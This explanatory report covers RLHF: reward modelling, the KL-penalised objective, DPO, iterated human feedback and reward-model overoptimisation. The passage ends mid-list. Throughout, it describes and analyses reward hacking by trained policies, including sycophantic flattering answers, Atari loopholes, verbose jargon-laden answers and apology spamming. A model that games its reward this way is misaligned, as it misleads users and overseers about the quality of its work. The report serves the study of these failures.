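# Exploration in RLHF: How Policies Expose Reward-Model Errors and What Repeated Human Feedback Does About Them

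## How RLHF trains a model from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any output a score. The system then trains by reinforcement learning (RL), roughly trial and error, to produce outputs that score highly. Developers use RLHF mostly on large language models, and much of the tone and helpfulness of current chatbots comes from it.

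RLHF suits goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, such as a good backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots, and taught one simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback on short video clips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) extended the method to text. The best-known version is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). Labellers preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time, and OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with nearly the same methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats InstructGPT's three stages as the canonical recipe,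 although developers now run many more rounds of training and add much more RL on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output for a given prompt. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, which RL researchers call a policy. In most RLHF the whole output counts as a single action, so an episode ends after the policy receives a prompt, produces one output, and gets one score.

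### Supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text rather than answer questions. In an example from Lambert, a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, receives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

The first stage corrects this by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. The dataset was small, with about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for RL. A fixed copy of it also serves as the reference policy, and a penalty keeps the policy being trained from straying too far from that copy.

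RLHF collects comparisons instead of more written answers partly because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point this out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and add that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. Training a model to imitate written answers also treats all departures from the text alike, while a person comparing two summaries can tell an invented fact from a change in wording. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a study of models that summarise Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observe that the training loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym.

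Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people for absolute scores instead of comparisons in early experiments, but found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

### The reward model

In the second stage, labellers see several outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

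The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The labels, however, are choices and not numbers, so training needs an assumption about how hidden scores give rise to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of output A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

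The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

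Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A above B by 1. If the labeller chose A, the loss is about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and the update narrows the gap between the scores more than agreement would have widened it.

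The predicted choices depend only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every output's score changes none of them, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' written answers averaged zero.

The formula also idealises labellers by implying that they almost never err when the gap in quality is large. Real people misclick and lose concentration at any gap, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Labellers also differ in their tastes. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation test, its reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. That is respectable given how often the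 labellers disagreed, but the score is still a proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward, which is the quality that people care about.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The third stage uses prompts but no human labels. The policy samples an output for a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an RL algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then samples again, so the outputs in this stage are on-policy, meaning that they come from the current policy. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts in this stage and updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

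Pursuing the score and nothing else is risky, since the policy may end up with outputs that the reward model overrates (overoptimisation). The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural, and the divergence is zero if the policies are identical. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful way, they aimed for 10 nats. At that divergence, outputs sampled from the policy are, by geometric mean, about 22,000 times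 as probable under the policy as under the reference policy.

This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an output y, the best policy is

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Each output keeps its reference probability as a starting weight, and its reward multiplies that weight. The proof is short. With some rearranging, the objective becomes a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution just given. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when the policy equals that distribution.

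The constant β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. Suppose two outputs are equally probable under the reference policy, and one scores 1 higher than the other. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring output e times as often, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. (It therefore produces that output 73% of the time when it produces either of the two, which matches the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller prefers it.) With β = 0.5 the ratio is about 7 to 1, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000 to 1. When β is very large, the optimal policy is almost the same as the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring output.

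The same formula shows how a rare kind of output can become common. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of output once in a million samples, and the reward model scores that kind 1.4 points above everything else. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces it about half the time, even if the reward model is wrong to give it the extra 1.4 points. An output that has zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score, but language models give almost no output a probability of exactly zero.

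Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. In the story task of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only style, so the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy close to the original model.

In practice, training may not reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with an artificial reward function for which they could estimate the best reward attainable at a given KL divergence. After two million sampled outputs, their policies were still well short of that reward, and longer training closed most of the gap.

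### Skipping the reward model

RL on a large language model is expensive and often unstable, because it involves several models at once and constant sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to aim at the same optimum without it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

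r(x, y) = β × log(new probability of y / reference probability of y) + β × log Z(x)

So any policy is the optimal policy for some reward function, and one can read that function off from how the policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible output, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is

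P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × log(new A / reference A) − β × log(new B / reference B))

where "new A" and "reference A" are the two policies' probabilities for output A. Every quantity on the right is easy to compute. DPO fits this expression to the labelled pairs with the same loss that would otherwise train a reward model, except that the parameters it adjusts are the policy's own. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, and it does so more strongly for pairs that the policy's implicit reward puts in the wrong order.

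Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the preferred output's probability and halved the other's. The implied difference in reward is only 0.14, and the implied chance that a labeller prefers the first is 53%. For that implied chance to be 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to shift by a factor of about 22,000. This is the same factor as in the RL case because the optimum is the same.

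Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent that fits this change of variables and predicts the same choices. But this equivalence concerns the optimum, and it doesn't guarantee that DPO and RL give the same result when trained on a limited number of pairs. RL applies the reward model to new outputs throughout training, while basic DPO never samples from the policy and learns only from the outputs already in its dataset.

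### Where the comparisons come from

In the classic pipeline, developers collect the comparisons once, before RL begins. They sample outputs from the supervised model, have people label them, and train the reward model on the result. Rafailov and colleagues describe both ordinary RLHF and DPO as using a static set of pairs that came from the supervised model. In this report, a "fixed dataset" means data collected this way. It is practical because developers can treat labelling, reward modelling and RL as separate jobs and finish each before starting the next.

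Not all the early projects followed this one-pass procedure. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons of their agents' current behaviour throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and the Reddit users who wrote the posts. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved outputs of supervised models, but some involved outputs of models already trained with PPO. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes repeated rounds of labelling and training as the normal practice. The one-pass version is best thought of as the textbook case, and as what a developer does when training on a public preference dataset.

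In that textbook case, the reward model learns from outputs typical of the reference policy. RL then uses the reward model to score the outputs of a policy that is moving away from the reference, towards whatever the reward model rates most highly.

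## Three meanings of exploration, and the argument in five premises

During RL, the policy produces new outputs that no labeller has seen. Researchers use "exploration" and "online training" for three different things a developer can do with these outputs.

The option that takes the fewest resources is to let the frozen reward model score the policy's outputs, as in the standard RL stage. The policy still explores in the usual RL sense, because it tries outputs that aren't in any dataset and learns which ones score well. We call this "sampling alone".

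A developer can also get fresh feedback by sending the outputs to people and retraining the reward model on their judgments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to do this in rounds. The developer trains the best policy they can, has crowdworkers compare its outputs, mixes the new comparisons with the old ones, trains a new reward model and a new policy, and repeats. The rounds can be long or short. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), by Asghari, Chute and colleagues, tests one version that gathers 25,600 simulated judgments before each retraining and another that adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every 64. Christiano and colleagues didn't use separate rounds, and instead had the agent act, people compare clips and the reward model retrain all at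 the same time.

The third practice concerns which outputs people see. A policy can produce far more outputs than people can label, and ordinary iterated RLHF labels whatever the policy happens to sample. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls this passive because it relies only on the policy's own randomness. Uncertainty-guided selection instead picks outputs whose estimated reward is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. Other methods give the policy a bonus for producing outputs of uncertain value. This can help when the reward model underrates a good output, because the policy soon stops producing low-scoring outputs and people then have no chance to correct the score. *Data-dependent Exploration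 for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) describes a version of this problem in which the policy abandons rarely sampled outputs too early.

### Which methods do what

Researchers use "online" and "offline" differently. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls a method online if the policy learns from its own current samples, even if the reward model never changes. Asghari and colleagues call this arrangement, with a fixed reward model, offline RLHF because all the labelled outputs come from the initial policy. Ziegler and colleagues use the terms to describe when people give their labels. Bai and colleagues say their use of "online" is unconventional because they train a new model each round instead of continuing with the old one.

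It is easier to ignore the names and ask what each method does:

| Method | Policy learns from new samples | New human labels correct the reward model | Uncertainty decides what people label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No | No |
| PPO-based RLHF with a frozen reward model | Yes | No | No |
| DPO on fresh samples scored by a frozen reward model | Yes | No | No |
| Iterated RLHF | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
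| Iterated RLHF with uncertainty-guided selection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PPO and DPO on fresh samples get the same answers, although people often present the two methods as rivals. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) uses DPO on fresh samples under the name "online iterative RLHF", but with a fixed preference model in place of human labelers. DPO can also use fresh feedback if people label the current policy's outputs between rounds. DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, so the new labels correct the reward implicit in the policy.

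AI judges don't fit neatly into the table. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a method that samples two outputs from the current model and uses another language model to pick the better one, because human labels cost too much. The judge can add information because it may detect faults that a reward model trained on the preference dataset would miss. But nobody corrects the judge, and the policy may learn to exploit its errors too.

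### Why results about sampling don't settle the case for fresh feedback

With a frozen reward model, the policy gets all its information about people's preferences through that model's scores. Drawing more samples provides more information about the scores but none about whether people agree with them.

Suppose output A has a true reward of 1, and output B, which contains an invented statistic, has a true reward of 0. The reward model gives A a 1 but gives B a 3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it predicts that labellers will prefer A 12% of the time, but they actually prefer it 73% of the time. Sampling alone does not reveal this error, because the reward model gives B a 3 whenever it appears, and the policy learns to produce B more often. Only new labels reveal it. If 100 labellers compare the two outputs, about 73 choose A, and retraining the reward model on their choices lowers B's score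 relative to A's.

Sampling alone may still be valuable. Tang and colleagues compared policies that learned from a fixed set of labelled pairs with policies that learned from their own samples, labelled by a preference model trained on the same pairs. The second group generally did better at a given KL divergence. Tang and colleagues point out that both methods start from the same human judgments, so the gain has to come from making better use of them. The experiment included no fresh feedback, so it can't show whether that helps. In both groups, performance rose and then fell as training went on, so sampling alone did not prevent overoptimisation.

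A finding that sampling produced no gain would have been no more decisive, because new labels might still have corrected errors that sampling leaves in place.

The same confusion can also happen in reverse. Comparing iterated RLHF with DPO on a fixed dataset changes both whether the policy learns from its own samples and where the labelled outputs come from, so the whole gain might come from the sampling. In a clean test, both policies learn from their own samples, and only the source of the labelled outputs differs. Asghari and colleagues include such a pair of methods. In one, all the labelled outputs come from the initial policy, and in the other, each round's outputs come from the latest policy.

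### From the 2017 paper to Lambert's complaint

The case for fresh feedback goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who found that an agent trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without trying to score. They concluded that feedback must be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on their summarisation tasks as the policy changed, so that the reward model's training data would continue to resemble the outputs it had to score.

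Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less trustworthy at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. A policy trained to score highly is a good source of that data, so they labelled its outputs to train the next reward model. They hypothesised that this would improve the reward model, which would allow a better policy, and so on.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, described exploration as "autonomous data collection" in *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF*, a 2023 post on the newsletter Interconnects, and complained that in RLHF "this is really not done". The process rewards a policy for coming up with new data only when that data exploits the reward model. Lambert mentioned this exception in passing, but it is the main point in the argument for fresh feedback. Lambert also blamed the practice of treating a whole output as one action,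 which leaves no sequence of actions over which a policy could learn new long-term behaviour. Lambert thought that, for the time being, exploration meant paying people to create data.

Taken literally, the complaint doesn't hold if exploration just means sampling, since PPO constantly samples new outputs. It fits much better if exploration means uncertainty-guided selection, because standard RLHF has no mechanism designed to find unfamiliar outputs. It also fits projects that collect labels once and never ask people for more.

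Lambert's later posts put more weight on exploration, though not always the same kind. In *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, from December 2023, Lambert asked how DPO makes up for lacking the feedback a policy gets when its samples are scored, which concerns only sampling. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, from May 2024, Lambert expected exploration through a model's own outputs to matter far more than the changes of style that RLHF was known for. That post defines online data to include both new samples from the policy and new labels from a retrained reward model. A later Interconnects post describes RLHF as "an iterative process" and reports five rounds of preference data for Meta's Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1. By then, the complaint applied less to large developers than to people training on public datasets.

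### The five premises

The argument that runs through this work has five premises:

1. A reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it learned from.
2. RL moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates.
3. People who see those outputs recognise their faults.
4. Retraining on these judgments removes the errors without opening equal ones elsewhere.
5. This yields more than the same effort spent on a fixed dataset.

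**Premise 1** would be false if a reward model predicted people's choices as well on the outputs of a heavily trained policy as on those of the reference policy. The word "only" is probably too strong, because Bai and colleagues found that their reward models gave lower scores to harmful chatbot replies in an outside dataset, even though those replies were probably quite unlike the training data. The weaker claim that errors grow as outputs become less familiar is enough for the argument.

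Even the weaker claim is hard to test, because a trained policy's outputs may also be better, and good outputs are harder to tell apart. One of Bai and colleagues' reward models was 74% accurate on comparisons from their base data and 67% accurate on comparisons of their iterated policies' outputs. It had trained on both kinds of data, so unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

**Premise 2** is about which errors the policy finds. An output is overrated if the reward model ranks it higher, relative to the alternatives, than people would on reflection. The premise would fail if proxy reward and true reward kept rising together throughout training. That could happen if the errors were too small or too rare for RL to find, or if the KL penalty stopped the policy before it reached them. Bai and colleagues saw something like the predicted behaviour at an early stage, when many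 of their policies urged users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help.

**Premise 3** would be false if the outputs that the reward model scores too highly also fooled the labellers. A fluent summary with an invented detail might fool them if nobody checked it against the original. Ordinary disagreement about which output is best is less of a threat. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four summaries, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers 46% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. More labels will average out those disagreements if they are random, but if most labellers make the same mistake, more labels will teach the reward model to make it too. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their training gave models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

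**Premise 4** requires that the new labels lower the scores of a whole kind of bad output, including examples that nobody labelled, and that the retrained reward model have no other errors just as large within the next policy's reach. One could check this by training a policy against each successive reward model and comparing proxy reward with true reward at the same KL divergence. If the gap doesn't shrink from round to round, the premise is false.

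It could also fail because of how developers collect the labels. On prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers choose the more harmful of two replies. Their data therefore showed what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply would look like, and asking which of two evasive replies was more harmful would hardly have helped. They also worried that RLHF makes a policy's outputs less varied, which narrows the data the next round can collect. As a partial remedy, they collected data from several snapshots of their policies at once.

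**Premise 5** is a comparison, so it depends on what counts as the same effort. Bai and colleagues' first comparison gave the iterated model about 20% more data and better training settings, so they needed a second experiment with equal amounts of data and identical settings. Even with equal numbers of labels, fresh feedback takes more time and computation. Developers have to wait for labellers between rounds, and Asghari and colleagues found that retraining from scratch becomes computationally burdensome as the rounds get shorter.

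The premise would be false if a fixed dataset did as well for the same total cost. Some developers already use preference pairs produced without the model they are training. According to Lambert's textbook, the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were trained on pairs in which a large Qwen model generated the preferred answer and a much smaller one generated the rejected answer.

Premise 5 could also be true for reasons that have little to do with the other four. Bai and colleagues expected comparisons between high-quality outputs to teach a reward model finer distinctions, which could help even if the policy had never exploited an error. So better results from iterated RLHF wouldn't by themselves show that the policy had exposed errors and that people had corrected them. To show that, an experiment has to track the reward model's errors as well as the quality of the final policy.

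## Why training against a reward model uncovers its errors

A reward model can predict people's choices accurately and still be a poor target for RL. Developers usually measure its accuracy on outputs like those it learned from, but RL moves the policy towards different ones.

### Distribution shift

This is a case of distribution shift, in which a model learns from one distribution of inputs and has to make predictions about another. Liu and colleagues point out that as RL continues, the policy may put much of its probability on outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. The reward model then has to extrapolate.

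Suppose people like summaries more as they get longer, up to 200 words, and less beyond that, but almost every summary in the preference data has fewer than 200 words. A reward model that scores summaries by length will fit this data well, but it will also give a 600-word summary a very high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use length as their example of this kind of error in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In other experiments, they had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

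More data of the same kind may not correct a reward model's errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses reward models that can't represent the true reward exactly. Training finds the best approximation for the outputs in the dataset, but a different one would be best for a later policy's outputs. RL may therefore fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. For example, a reward model that can only fit a straight line to length will keep overrating 600-word summaries no matter how many short ones people compare.

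### Why RL finds overrated outputs

Distribution shift explains why errors grow, but the errors that training uncovers are mostly overestimates because of the optimisation. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and RL makes it more probable in either case. An output that the reward model underrates becomes less probable, so training is less likely to reveal its error.

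Suppose a user asks whether the budget in a business plan adds up, and it doesn't. The policy can give a plain answer that is harmless but useless, a good answer that finds the mistake, or a flattering answer that praises the budget. The reference policy gives these with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model scores the first two correctly, but it has seen few flattering answers and gives them a 3. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these results:

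| | Plain | Good | Flattering but wrong | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| β = 2 | 37% | 60% | 3% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| β = 1 | 25% | 66% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| β = 0.5 | 6% | 44% | 49% | 1.93 | −0.55 |

At β = 2, RL works as intended: the good answer gains most of the probability that the plain answer loses, and true reward rises. True reward peaks near β = 1.8 and then falls as β decreases, because the flattering answer's two extra points of proxy reward carry more weight. At β = 0.5, they multiply its odds against the good answer by e⁴, or about 55, which is enough to make up for its rarity. Proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so a developer who tracks only proxy reward would think the model was still improving.

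The reward model never changes, but its accuracy at ranking two answers of different kinds drops from 96% when the answers come from the reference policy to 10% when they come from the β = 0.5 policy.

This also makes the policy useful for finding errors. A labeller who compares two answers from the reference policy has a 2% chance of seeing a flattering one. With the β = 0.5 policy the chance is 74%, and the new labels can correct the score.

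An equally large error in the other direction has very different effects. If a blunt but excellent answer with a true reward of 3 and a proxy reward of −2 replaces the flattering one, the policy at β = 0.5 gives the blunt answer about once in 22,500 samples. Expected true reward still rises from 0.52 to 0.88. The policy misses a better answer but doesn't produce a bad one, and labellers almost never see the blunt answer.

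*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs. Proxy reward and true quality are again positively correlated across the reference policy's outputs, but RL still moves probability to a rare bad output.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule for which behaviours become more common. The optimal policy shows more of a behaviour than the reference policy if, across the reference policy's outputs, the behaviour is positively correlated with the weight exp(r/β). When β is large, this means that a behaviour becomes more common if outputs with it have a higher average reward than outputs without it. When β is small, the highest-scoring outputs dominate the weighting, so a behaviour that scores badly on average can still become more common if a few instances of it score extremely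 well.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the rule on real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a reward model pick the best of N responses. Increasing N made the chosen response agree with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. So a reward model can increase flattery on some prompts and reduce it on others, and its scores on the reference policy's outputs predict which will happen.

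### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

Human labels are too expensive to measure true reward throughout training, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model built for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. While optimising against a proxy, they could use the gold model's score as the "true" reward and measure it as often as they liked.

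They optimised the proxy reward using RL with PPO, without a KL penalty in most experiments, and using best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

With both methods, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R for the gain in gold reward. The fitted curves are

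best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

RL: R = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is how fast gold reward improves at first and b is how fast the reward model's errors eat into the improvement. For best-of-n, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/2b. The whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For RL the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. (The RL curve can't be right very close to the start, where it has infinite slope.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

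Gao and colleagues think the fall in true reward comes mainly from extrapolation errors like the one about length, because random noise in the scores doesn't explain it. Suppose proxy reward is the sum of true reward and independent noise, which are both normally distributed with the same variance. Outputs that score 2 points above average on proxy reward are then, on average, 1 point above average on true reward. Picking outputs with higher proxy reward therefore raises true reward by less than proxy reward, but doesn't lower it.

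In RL, larger reward models reduced the later damage but didn't speed up the early gains. As the number of parameters grew, *b* shrank smoothly while *a* stayed about the same.

Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data also gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same data brought no gain, while training once on four times as much data did substantially better.

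These results support both premises, but no people were involved. Gao and colleagues warn that their setup might not transfer to human labellers, because reward models tend to be correlated with one another. The setup also can't capture cases where the labels don't match what people want.

### What later experiments confirm and revise

The same rise and fall appears with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge checks. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another company graded the policy's answers to questions outside the training data. On a hard medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from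 its peak within 600 steps.

The stronger judge can also make mistakes, but as Yang and colleagues argue, a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down and wouldn't make it fall while the other curve rises. A bias that changed with the policy could do that, so they also looked at the answers, which had become more like templates.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a formula for the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used each one to select responses by best-of-n. The highest gold reward achievable with each reward model grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is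 uncertain. The steeply diminishing returns are much clearer, because a straight line fitted badly.

Their theory treats the true rewards of possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A divergence of K nats lets a policy pick roughly the best of e^K outputs, which limits its gain to σ√(2K). The data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and carry no information about any others, so the gain can't be much more than σ√(2 log 2M). Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, the policy can move further from the reference, but the data doesn't show which outputs are better. By this reckoning, a hundred times as much data allows only about 4.6 more nats of useful optimisation. The proof assumes that developers choose which outputs to compare without knowing anything about the outputs' rewards, so it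 doesn't cover fresh feedback, where earlier labels shape the policy that produces later outputs.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges that picked the better of two stories. A fixed 32-billion-parameter evaluator, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings. As in the earlier work, larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

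But a judge's accuracy on a fixed dataset was a poor guide to how good a policy it would train. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, yet judges that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge trained a worse policy after further training raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%. These results fit premise 1, since accuracy on human-written stories may not carry over to stories the policy writes. They don't prove it, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and the gold evaluator may be less reliable on the policy's stories.

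The gold ratings may not be fully reliable. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. Most readers would presumably consider that a fault, but the gold rating hardly reflected it.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a policy's size can affect when it peaks. With the reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their peak at the end of the run. Gao and colleagues had found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The two findings may be compatible, because the first is measured in training steps and the second in KL divergence. Both measures matter to a developer deciding when to collect new labels.

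True reward does not always rise and then fall during optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that if a reward model adds the same constant to every true reward, it gets every score wrong but ranks all outputs correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the errors are. Some experiments fit patterns other than a rise and fall. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty for leaving the reference policy, gold ratings mostly went up, and no decline in the range they tested was severe enough to cancel the benefit. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a legal-reasoning model, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 while proxy reward rose.

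Premise 2 therefore holds as a strong tendency. Whether it applies in a given training run depends on whether the reward model has a serious error that the policy can reach.

### What policies exploit

Some of the clearest evidence comes from video games, where the game's score gives the true reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games using comparisons of short clips, mostly with simulated labels derived from the score. They then froze the reward model from the end of a successful run and trained a new agent against it. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the agent found loopholes that raised its predicted reward while its actual score collapsed. Training against the frozen reward model did not give significantly better results than training against one that kept learning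 in any of the nine games, even though the frozen model had a full run's labels from the start.

The loopholes involved timing. The learned rewards matched the game score quite well over 1,000 steps but less well over the labelled 25-step clips, and in some games an agent could exploit slightly mistimed rewards. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. Retraining seems to help less reliably in language models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that it slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each round.

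Language models exploit different things:

- **Length and confident tone.** Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* is an extreme case. After training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and more legal jargon, but its accuracy had dropped by 43 percentage points. Of 320 test questions, it now got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 the other way round.
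- **Apologies.** *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising until training collapsed.
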